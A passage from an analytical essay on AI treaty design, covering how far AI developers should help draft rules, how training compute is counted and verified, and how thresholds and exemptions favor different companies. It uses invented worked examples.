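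La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports that a Global Times editorial summarized the plan as strangling China's AI industry first and negotiating a slowdown afterwards. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. If developers from one country helped set the security standard in the imagined license, Chinese companies could expect that standard to match what those developers already did.

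These are state newspapers, and their government wants the chips that Amodei would withhold. China Daily accepted that some of the dangers are real and called for cooperation on them. But a Chinese negotiator could believe Amodei is sincere and still distrust a clause from a company that openly wants China to fall behind.

Leaving American developers out might therefore make an agreement easier for Beijing to accept. Washington would presumably want DeepSeek and Alibaba kept out in return. Neither government could easily check whether the other's officials were still consulting their own companies, so a formal ban might only make the advice harder to detect.

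### Could governments manage without them?

The obvious objection is that negotiators won't know enough to write a workable rule without the companies' help. They might require a test that nobody can perform, or define the licensed activity so loosely that a developer could avoid the license by splitting its training into several runs. They would still hear from chipmakers and smaller rivals such as Cohere, which have their own interests in the wording.

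Critics reply that governments can build or buy the expertise. The United States and Britain already have government institutes that study advanced AI, and the European Union has an AI Office. Governments can also pay universities and independent evaluators of AI systems, such as METR, which Amodei himself suggests for monitoring developers from inside. Governments don't usually need an industry's agreement before they regulate it, so the claim that companies obey rules they helped to write is a weak reason to let them draft the agreement.

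This reply works best for general knowledge, such as how developers train models and what tests can detect. Many people outside the companies understand these things, and a government could learn more by training its own models. The reply works less well for facts about a particular site. No university can say how a company has wired its newest data center or who can copy the weights stored there. A government could legally compel the company to answer without involving it in the drafting, but would still need people who could tell whether the answers were true.

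## The case for a limited technical role

Under the middle view, developers would supply facts, comment on published drafts and let officials try out procedures at the developers' sites. Officials and independent experts would write the text, and states would decide its content. A developer could tell negotiators that a clause won't work but would have no vote on the replacement.

### Questions of fact and questions of policy

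In a limited technical role, developers would answer questions of fact, and only states would answer questions of policy. Two competent engineers with the same records should agree on how many operations a training run used, whatever they want from the treaty. But people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how many operations should trigger a duty, because some worry more about unlicensed models and others about the burden of licensing.

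The trouble is that some questions are both. Take the imagined treaty that requires a license to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and suppose a developer builds its model in stages. It spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. An older model uses another 2 × 10^25 to write practice material for the new one. Whether the developer needs a license depends on what "training run" means:

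| What counts as the training run | Total FLOP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage separately | 7 × 10^25 at most | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning together | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Both, plus the writing of practice material | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

If negotiators asked the developer's engineers to define a training run, the engineers might describe one uninterrupted job on one cluster of chips, because that is how they schedule their work. The answer would be honest, but using it as the definition would exempt the model. For models with this mix of stages, counting only pretraining has the same effect as raising the threshold on the combined total from 10^26 to about 1.6 × 10^26. The engineers' answer could therefore raise the effective threshold before states negotiate the number.

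One way around this is to ask developers to compare possible definitions instead of proposing one. They would list the definitions, estimate what measurement would cost under each, and work out which existing models each would cover. Other experts would check the figures, and states would choose. States could still miss a definition that nobody had listed.

The same difficulty affects existing laws. The EU's AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty "hinges on one definition". OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

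OpenAI's proposal for a US federal framework, published in June 2026, leaves similar gaps. According to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, the proposal ties duties on testing, whistleblowers and liability to the term "severe risk" without defining it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would later work out how to measure the main dangers with the companies it was assessing. Through this technical work, the companies would help decide which of their own models the duties covered.

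### Two proposals for limiting the companies' part

Brookings asks the G7 to make the companies' proposed standards enforceable, and it also wants governments and civil society to help write them. Companies would therefore still help write the standards, which is more than a strict version of the middle view would allow, but governments would oversee the process.

Brookings also warns against limiting the standards to technical matters. AI companies already cooperate on technical standards, such as the protocols that let models use outside software, but these seldom address how products affect the people who depend on them. Brookings wants standards for behavior too, including audits and fair access to computing power for other businesses. Without these, it argues, companies would get the uniform rules they want and governments would only appear to be holding them to account. This warning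 matters for the middle view because an agreement that limits companies to technical questions must still settle political ones.

Most of the Brookings examples concern competition rather than catastrophic risk, so the proposal would need considerable adaptation to serve as a plan for an AI treaty. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors and says donations did not influence the commentary.

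Hanley and Rao (2026) work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "a ruse". But they still want a structure for safety talks between companies, to serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

Amodei also wants officials involved. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as writing that, for antitrust reasons, it would help for the US government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions", and treats this as evidence that he wants official cover for a cartel. An official who attends could provide that cover or prevent a cartel, depending on whether the official sets the agenda and understands the discussion.

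Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises rival companies on how to collaborate without breaking American law. It recommends that they define the project narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions, and adopt rules on who may take part. A government could impose much the same conditions on developers that advise its negotiators.

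### Safeguards and the failures they address

Some of the safeguards below come from Brookings and the legal advice. The others respond to problems that appeared in American AI policy during 2026.

| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Officials publish every company's submission | A company asks for a favorable clause in private |
| A second source confirms every factual claim | Negotiators build a rule on a mistaken or self-serving figure |
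| Rivals and academics join the technical discussions | One company's way of working becomes everyone's rule |
| Civil society takes part | The text covers only what interests engineers and companies |
| Governments pay for their own experts | Officials can't tell a good answer from a bad one |
| A narrow agenda, with limits on sensitive information | Safety talks turn into talks about prices or release dates |
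| States can enforce the result | Companies help write the rules and then ignore them |

A White House meeting in August illustrates the case for publishing developers' submissions. Officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government would review frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to make the details public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to a voluntary framework and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Published submissions would have shown those labs what their larger rivals had asked for, though not what anyone said by phone.

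A second source is useful only if it is independent of the first. David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, disputes METR's independence from Anthropic, alleging that the evaluator is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks opposes the regulation that Amodei wants, and shared connections do not show that METR's findings are wrong. Still, a negotiator would learn more by checking a figure from Anthropic with someone whose interests differ, such as a power company or a foreign university.

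Rivals have a motive to expose a self-serving answer, but they may give one of their own. Academics usually have no product at stake, though some depend on companies for research money or computing power. Negotiators would do best to hear both and ask each what the other got wrong.

Public expertise may be the hardest safeguard to provide. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of the September pacing debate, mentions $10 million for CAISI, a small sum compared with what frontier developers spend. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. An underfunded CAISI would therefore miss its deadlines, and developers could release models it had not finished evaluating.

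The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover. But qualified staff may be hard to find. *The Federal AI Moat*, published by The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic, argues that nearly everyone qualified to evaluate frontier models already works in the same small circle of organizations. That is probably an exaggeration, but a government that wants independent experts may have to train some of them itself.

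### How states might draft a duty to declare data centers

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would require states to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. A milder treaty might cover only sites large enough to train a model that needs a license. The following hypothetical example, which uses invented figures for chip speed in practice, shows who would do what.

1. **States choose the aim.** American officials worry that China "could be hiding large data centers", a question that *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on an online forum, lists among those a US government would ask before slowing down. China has the same worry about the United States. Both want to know about every site that could carry out 10^26 operations in 90 days.

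2. **Developers answer factual questions in writing.** Officials ask how fast the chips run in practice. One developer replies that its H100s reach 25 percent of their theoretical speed. At that rate, a 90-day run would need about 52,000 of them.

3. **Other experts check the answer.** A government laboratory runs its own test and gets 40 percent, which brings the number down to about 32,500 chips. Had negotiators used the developer's figure, a site with 40,000 chips would have escaped the duty. The developer may have been honest, since some kinds of training use chips less efficiently, so officials publish both figures and ask it to explain the gap.

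4. **States make the policy choices.** A patient cheat could train for a year instead of 90 days and would need only about 8,000 chips. Engineers can calculate that number, but they can't say how patient a cheat states should guard against. The states settle on a year. They also have to decide whether several linked buildings count as one site, and they do so after seeing which existing data centers each definition would cover.

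5. **Officials write and publish a draft.** A cloud company comments that a building's owner often doesn't know which chips the tenants have installed, and the drafters move the duty to whoever operates the chips. A developer asks them to exempt sites that only run finished models. States refuse, because the operator could use the same chips for training.

6. **States agree on the text.** Each state must declare every site, or group of linked sites, whose chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. It must do so at least 60 days before the operator switches them on. An annex lists the theoretical speed of each type of chip, so that states can add new chips without renegotiating the clause.

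Developers affected the clause through the speed figure and through comments on the draft. The speed figure was more dangerous because it looked like a routine engineering detail but would have changed the number of chips by more than half.

### What each side objects to

Opponents of developer involvement can object that this arrangement still lets companies influence how the facts are presented, for instance by calling an unwelcome measurement impractical. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. Consulting a second source can correct a company's false answers, but it helps less when nobody has thought to ask the right question.

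Banking offers some support for this worry. Central banks and bank supervisors write the Basel Committee's capital standards, and banks comment on published drafts, much as developers would under the middle view. Although supervisors wrote the version agreed in 2004, it let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and therefore how much capital they needed. In 2017 the committee limited how far those models could reduce the requirement.

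Excluding developers from the drafting would not fully solve this problem, because a government that compelled them to hand over records would still depend on what they had chosen to record. The government would also lose developers' comments, which might alert it to a bad clause.

Supporters of a larger role for developers are more likely to complain that all this checking takes too long. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as saying that an international standard for AI risk management took four to five years to develop. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 but four years later still had not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Meanwhile, Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's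 calls* (2026) quotes David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, as saying that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks".

Robinson, though, was criticizing the voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September, not asking for companies to take over. He called the accord "no substitute for hard law". It is only 308 words long. It promises "robust internal controls" and an outside auditor, and it leaves open whether these steps should later become law, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Governments can move quickly if they leave out definitions, but inspectors would need those definitions before they could check anything.

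Delay would matter most in an emergency. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a US-China treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills people, and says the technology to verify such a deal does not yet exist. If he is right, negotiators might have only days to write a text, with no time to find a second source for each figure. They would probably use whatever definitions were available, including the companies' own. Governments that wanted to limit developers' role would therefore need to start the technical work well before they had a mandate to negotiate.

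## Whether states need developers to count training compute

In the data-center example, officials asked a developer how fast its chips ran and got a figure that would have exempted a large site from the duty. Training compute is a good test of how much states depend on such answers, because the method for calculating it is public but developers keep most of the inputs private.

### Two ways of counting

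An engineer can calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware.

The calculation from the model needs the number of parameters, which is another name for the weights, and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model learns from. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. That makes roughly six operations per parameter for every token:

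training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The calculation from the hardware needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the theoretical speed from the data-center example. Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The European Commission (2025) gives both formulas in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models and lets companies use either.

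A hypothetical model has 500 billion parameters and is trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. The developer trains it for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 20,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40 percent utilization.

From the model: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.07 × 10^13) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

From the hardware: 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

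The two formulas don't always match so well on real figures. The Commission estimated the compute behind eight small models, partly from model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish. One card, for a language model with 1 billion parameters, listed 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilization and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the other formula to give that result, the developer would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model whose tokens the Commission listed. Probably the chips ran far below 50 percent utilization, or they spent many of those hours on something else, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. The card doesn't include enough detail to tell which, but the developer's records would.

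After those 90 days, the hypothetical developer uses another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data (training material written by a model), bringing the total to about 1.07 × 10^26. As in the earlier licensing example, whether the model crosses a threshold of 10^26 depends on the counting rule.

Counting rules mattered less a few years ago. Pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute goes into AI models. In the invented example, pretraining makes up 58 percent.

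### What existing rules count

Governments and companies have already published counting rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule similarly. The main industry text is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

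| Does this count? | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No specific rule |
| Synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer throws away | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | No, if only people learned from them | No specific rule | No |
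| Training of a larger model that teaches this one | No | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Low-precision operations | Yes, like any others | Yes, whether integer or floating-point | Yes, like any others |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | No specific rule | No |

Under the Commission's rule, the hypothetical model's training compute is 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53 it is 8.7 × 10^25, unless a regulator argues that generating the synthetic data was part of the training run. California's threshold is 10^26, so the developer's duties there could depend on that argument. The model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 under either count.

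Under the Commission's rule on synthetic data, companies needn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. If a treaty copied this rule, the invented developer could publish its synthetic data and lower its compute count from 1.07 × 10^26 to 8.7 × 10^25. Its competitors could then use the data, but some developers might accept that to avoid needing a license.

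An inspector would have to see the training log to know which operations from a failed run to exclude, because the finished model may build on part of that run. If the developer had trained for 36 days, found a fault and started again from scratch, it would have used another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which neither the Commission nor the Forum would count. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and they can go back to a copy from before the fault appeared. The count should then exclude only the part of the failed run after that copy was saved.

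Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. It causes the most trouble when one company fine-tunes another's model. In the EU, a model fine-tuned by its original developer remains the same model, but another company that fine-tunes it takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). That company may not know the original total. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold instead, so the second company could have checked its own compute against it. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis.

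Distillation is training a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model that it never sells, then uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to distill it into a product. The Commission leaves the large model's training out of the product's total, though it would count any private material the large model wrote for the product as synthetic data. This omission matters less if a treaty licenses training, because the large model would need its own license. A rule that applied only to models on sale might cover neither model, because the large one isn't sold and the product's total could fall below the threshold.

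*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a much wider rule, which would count every computation that could have changed the finished model, including the training of other models that supplied its data, back to the point where a person made a significant change. The distilled product's count would then include the full 3 × 10^26. This closes the gap, but a developer would need records from every company whose models had written any of its training text, and much of that text comes from the open internet. No developer could supply a complete count, so inspectors could not produce one either.

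Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. For these models, the first formula should count only the active parameters, because the others are not used in the computation. A model with 1 trillion parameters might use 100 billion for each token. With 20 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the full number gives 1.2 × 10^26. The smaller figure is correct, and there is little dispute about it, but someone who knew only the model's advertised size would overestimate the training compute by a factor of ten.

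Number precision is the amount of memory a chip uses for each number. Many chips can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission and the Forum both count each operation once, whatever the precision. The counting rule is therefore clear, but an outsider who assumed 16-bit numbers when the developer had used 8-bit ones could miss half the operations.

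The Commission and the Forum also agree on excluding repeated calculations. Developers sometimes discard intermediate results to free memory and recalculate them later. If a developer repeats all the work of making each prediction, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, so a meter on the chips would record a third more operations than the rule would count.

Compute used to run a finished model for its users usually falls outside these rules, since the EU's count covers work done before deployment. Some models give better answers when they calculate for longer, so a small training total may understate what they can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include this compute. *Keep the Future Human* would measure it separately, which seems cleaner than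 adding it to a training total. Even then, a developer might save its model's answers to customers and later train a new model on them. Compute first used to serve customers would then also have produced synthetic training data, and only the developer would know.

The companies' advantage in writing these rules looks small. The Commission published a working paper for comment and then issued guidelines that go further than the Forum's brief, notably on synthetic data. On precision, discarded versions and repeated calculations, the Commission reached the same answers as the Forum had a year earlier. That could reflect industry influence, but engineers with no stake might well have chosen the same rules.

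Officials also have to decide how much error to allow. The Forum would accept shortcuts that change the total by less than 5 percent. The Commission accepts a company's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30 percent, partly because companies may have to estimate before training ends. With that margin, the invented developer could report as little as 8.3 × 10^25 for a model that took 1.07 × 10^26. A treaty with a threshold of 10^26 would need a narrower margin, or a rule that anyone whose estimate plus the margin reaches the threshold must apply for a license.

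### What outsiders can establish

Knowing how to count training compute doesn't help much without the inputs to the calculation. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper that defends compute as a basis for regulation, argues that outsiders can verify how much was used. This is broadly right for the total number of operations that a group of chips could have performed, but it is harder to defend when a rule counts only some operations.

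Chip makers know each chip's peak speed and how many they have sold to whom, but they don't normally know what buyers compute with them. A cloud provider, which rents out chips in its data centers, knows more, including how many chips each customer rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use is an upper limit on the size of any one training run. According to the paper, few of a provider's customers are likely to be able to train a frontier model, so officials could ignore nearly everyone else.

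Suppose a customer rents 5,000 of the invented chips for 180 days. Even at full speed, the chips could perform only 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so the provider can show that the customer stayed below 10^26 without looking at its work. But if the chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, the maximum rises to 1.6 × 10^26 and the provider can no longer show this. Nor can it do so for a customer that rents 20,000 chips for the same period, since those chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations even at the lower speed. A customer could also spread its work over several providers, and then someone would have to add up the providers' figures.

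These checks are weakest when one company fills several roles. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs them in its own data centers and trains its models on them. If a state asked the chip designer, the cloud provider and the developer about one of these training runs, all three answers would come from Google.

Outside estimators usually work from public information, which may be all they need for an open model. Developers of closed models seldom publish the number of parameters, tokens or chip-hours, so estimators have to reason from reports about data centers, spending or the length of a training run, and the errors multiply. Suppose an estimator knows that the invented developer had between 18,000 and 22,000 chips, trained for 60 to 120 days and reached a utilization of 25 to 50 percent. None of those ranges is very wide, but together they allow anything from 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26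 FLOP for pretraining alone. The estimate would be useful for following the industry's growth, but an inspector couldn't use it to determine whether the developer had broken a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

Outsiders disagree about whether any model has passed this threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* stated that no current model had reached 10^26 FLOP and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI estimates that two xAI models, Grok 3 and Grok 4, exceeded it. Brookings was wrong about the distance, because Meta had reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third of the threshold, to pretrain a version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. It is harder for outsiders to prove whether any model had passed the threshold, because they have to rely on estimates for companies that don't publish their records.

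Utilization is probably the most awkward input, because it varies with the model and the skill of the engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists finding the best utilization for a given task and cluster as an open research problem. A dishonest developer could exploit the uncertainty by understating its utilization. If the invented developer claimed that its chips ran at 25 percent, inspectors would expect its pretraining to take 144 days. At the true 40 percent, it would finish in 90 days and could use the other 54 for an undeclared run of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Its chip-hours would still match its declaration.

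*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check for forbidden training runs without measuring every run exactly. A data center would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would check the entries, for instance by rerunning some of the work. The operator would have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the hypothetical chips. A center with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to explain at least 92 percent of them. If inspectors cautiously assumed 100 percent utilization, the operator would have to explain about 97 percent.

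Scher and Thiergart accept that such a demonstration is difficult and note that a state could divide a secret run among many smaller data centers. Even so, under their method inspectors would no longer have to trust a developer's estimate of one model's training compute, but they would need the developer's workload records and some way to test them.

States could also reduce their dependence on developers with a cruder rule that counts every operation on a developer's declared chips between the start of training and the model's release. Inspectors wouldn't need to separate out failed runs, repeated calculations or synthetic data generation. But safety tests would count too, so a developer close to the limit would have a reason to do fewer of them. The Commission excludes tests from its total, but an inspector can apply that exclusion only by learning which operations were tests.

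A state can therefore write a counting rule without developers' help, and it can often show on its own that a small company is far below a threshold. But it needs information from inside the company when a model is close to the threshold or when the rule has many exceptions. It could get that information by legally requiring the company to hand over records. New training methods are harder to deal with, since a developer may use one for months before outsiders learn it exists.

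### A blind comparison

A blind comparison would show how far outsiders' estimates are from companies' records. Several developers would give a government laboratory their compute records for recent closed models, broken down by pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded work. Estimators, chip makers and cloud providers would each submit a figure and an error range before seeing any of the records. The laboratory would then check how often the true value fell within each outsider's range and how often each outsider put the model on the correct side of a threshold.

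The developer could repeat the exercise, giving the outsiders one more fact each time, such as the number of chips, then their utilization, then the number of tokens. If the number of chips were enough to bring most estimates within 30 percent of the records, states could rely mainly on cloud providers and physical inspection. If estimates stayed wrong by a factor of three until the outsiders saw the training logs, any workable treaty would need to include a right to inspect those logs.

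The laboratory would also have to make sure that the records were honest, or the outsiders' correct estimates might be marked wrong. One safeguard would be to collect forecasts early. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could tell their home governments the expected dates and compute of a frontier run before it begins. A developer that had forecast 10^26 FLOP and later handed over records showing half as much would have to explain the difference. For models still in training, the laboratory could also compare the records with electricity use, or ask to observe part of the training.

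## Thresholds and exemptions, and whom each choice favors

A rule for counting compute has no effect until states choose how much compute triggers a duty. They may also measure something else, such as sales, and they will have to list exceptions. Each choice determines which companies the agreement covers, and a company can often work out whether it will be covered before the negotiators can.

### What a threshold can measure

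The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. California's SB 53 and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both start at 10^26. The ban in the If Anyone Builds It treaty draft starts at 10^24, a hundredth of the two US thresholds. Compute thresholds favor companies with skilled engineers, because a company that can build the same model with half the operations may escape a duty that a less efficient rival can't. They also favor companies that build on someone else's model. A company near the threshold can stop training just below it, or move work into a stage that the rule doesn't count.

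A capability threshold would address the danger more directly. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model law for US states that would cover general-purpose AI models that could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control. Read literally, that could include a startup's chatbot, since it could talk a vulnerable person into self-harm. A company could try to avoid coverage by testing its model half-heartedly or by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The draft addresses refusal training by counting what the model could do after further fine-tuning, but someone would still have to test that properly. A treaty that licenses training would face a bigger problem, because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

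Legislators use revenue thresholds to spare small firms. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a House draft from June 2026 used the same figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, defines a "large" developer as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, published in June, proposes covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

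Whether a rule joins its thresholds with "and" or "or" can matter more than the amounts. Anthropic's rule would cover a laboratory that trains models above 10^26 FLOP, spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same laboratory would have to report on its models and on serious incidents, but it would not need a published safety framework or a yearly audit. The bill's top tier, whose members must give a licensed outside verifier continuing access, includes only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that spent $3 billion a year would reach only $9 billion and fall outside that tier, even if it had the most capable model in the country.

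Companies can also rearrange their revenue. The FRONTIER Act includes affiliates' figures, so a developer couldn't hide sales in a subsidiary, but the developer could let an independent partner sell the model and record most of the income. Anthropic's revenue test counts only "AI-derived" revenue, which would lead to disputes over whether a search engine's advertising income comes from AI. Anthropic's spending test would probably cover such a company anyway.

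A treaty could set its threshold by number of users, as the EU's Digital Services Act does in putting its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a treaty would apply mainly to consumer chatbots and favor companies that sell to a few large businesses or governments. It would also miss a powerful model that only its developer uses, so this threshold seems a poor fit for an agreement about dangerous capabilities.

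Some drafters combine several tests. Another of the Future of Life Institute's model laws would cover only models that are capable in several domains, took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. This exempts more of the harmless models than any single test would, but a company can avoid coverage if its model fails just one test.

### Five companies and three drafts

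The companies below are invented. Draft A covers any model above 10^25 FLOP. Draft B requires both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue. Draft C covers any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. All three count only training a company does itself.

| Company | Training compute and annual revenue | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
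| Leading closed developer | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 billion | In | In | In |
| Fast follower | 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $800 million | In | Out | In |
| Open-weight developer | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $100 million | In | Out | In |
| State laboratory | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue | In | Out | Out |
| Startup that fine-tunes an open model for hacking | 2 × 10^23 FLOP, $5 million | Out | Out | In |

The fast follower and the open-weight developer would want Draft B, the only one that doesn't cover them. The startup would be happy with A or B, and the state laboratory with B or C, at least until its models improve.

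Every draft would cover the leading developer, so it has to consider who else each one covers. Draft B would bind it alone. It would prefer A if it worried most about the state laboratory, and C if it worried most about low-cost specialists like the startup. If it asks for a wider threshold, it may be worried about safety, its competitors or both, and the request alone wouldn't show which.

Anthropic's June rule would cover the leader and, if most of its revenue came from AI, the fast follower, but would exempt the startup. It would cover the open-weight developer only if that developer spent more than $1 billion a year. The same spending threshold would apply to the state laboratory, if the law covered government bodies.

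The *If Anyone Builds It* limits would restrict all five. The first four have models far above the 10^24 ban. The startup's fine-tuning, at 2 × 10^23, would exceed the lower limit of 10^23 for post-training. The startup could still train a new model from scratch with four times as much compute if its government declared the run in advance and the treaty's agency did not block it. If states let companies keep selling their existing models, the leading developer would lose its next model but keep its lead, because nobody could legally train a model to overtake it.

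### Exemptions

A company that can't avoid a threshold may still be able to use an exemption.

| Exemption | Who gains most | How a company could stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Leading closed developer | Keep its best model in-house and use it to build the next one |
| Academic research | Startup with university partners | Have a university carry out the training |
| Open weights | Open-weight developer | Publish the weights but earn its money from a hosted version |
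| National security | State laboratory and defense contractors | Train a commercial model under a government contract |
| Models already released | Leading closed developer and fast follower | Release early, then keep improving the model under its old name |

The internal-use exemption is probably the most valuable, because the company with the strongest model gains the most from using it for research. American drafters have become less willing to grant it. SB 53 requires large developers to review their risk assessments before extensive internal use of a model, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). But under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the reports on internal use that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public records act, so competitors and the public may never see them. The FRONTIER Act would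 go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the internal use of a dangerous model.

The value of an academic exemption depends on the threshold. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its theoretical speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, training at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which hardly any university could afford. Training at the treaty draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which many could. Exempting universities would therefore exempt almost no runs under California's threshold, but it could exempt many from the treaty draft's ban. Negotiators could reduce that number by exempting a run only if no company paid for it or received the weights.

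The EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act treat open weights in nearly opposite ways. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. This makes extra work for open-weight developers, but the case for it is strong, since a government that later suspended the model could not recall the copies.

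States would want a national-security exemption for themselves. The FRONTIER Act leaves "lawful activity of the Federal Government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. If every party to a treaty claimed the same exception, the agreement would bind private companies but not state laboratories. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft keeps governments under the ban but lets the treaty's agency adjust its checks to a site's national-security sensitivity. A company with military customers would then have a reason to get its data center classed as sensitive.

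Rules on released models can favor established companies even without a formal exemption. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and test results, when it weakened safeguards or released a model materially more capable than any covered model it had already released. A leader that had already released a very strong model could add several weaker ones without a new card, while a newcomer would need one for its first covered model. Publishing a card is a small burden, but if a licensing treaty used the same rule, the newcomer would have to wait for permission to release its model, and the leader could release its weaker ones without waiting.

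### The bill that Anthropic wrote

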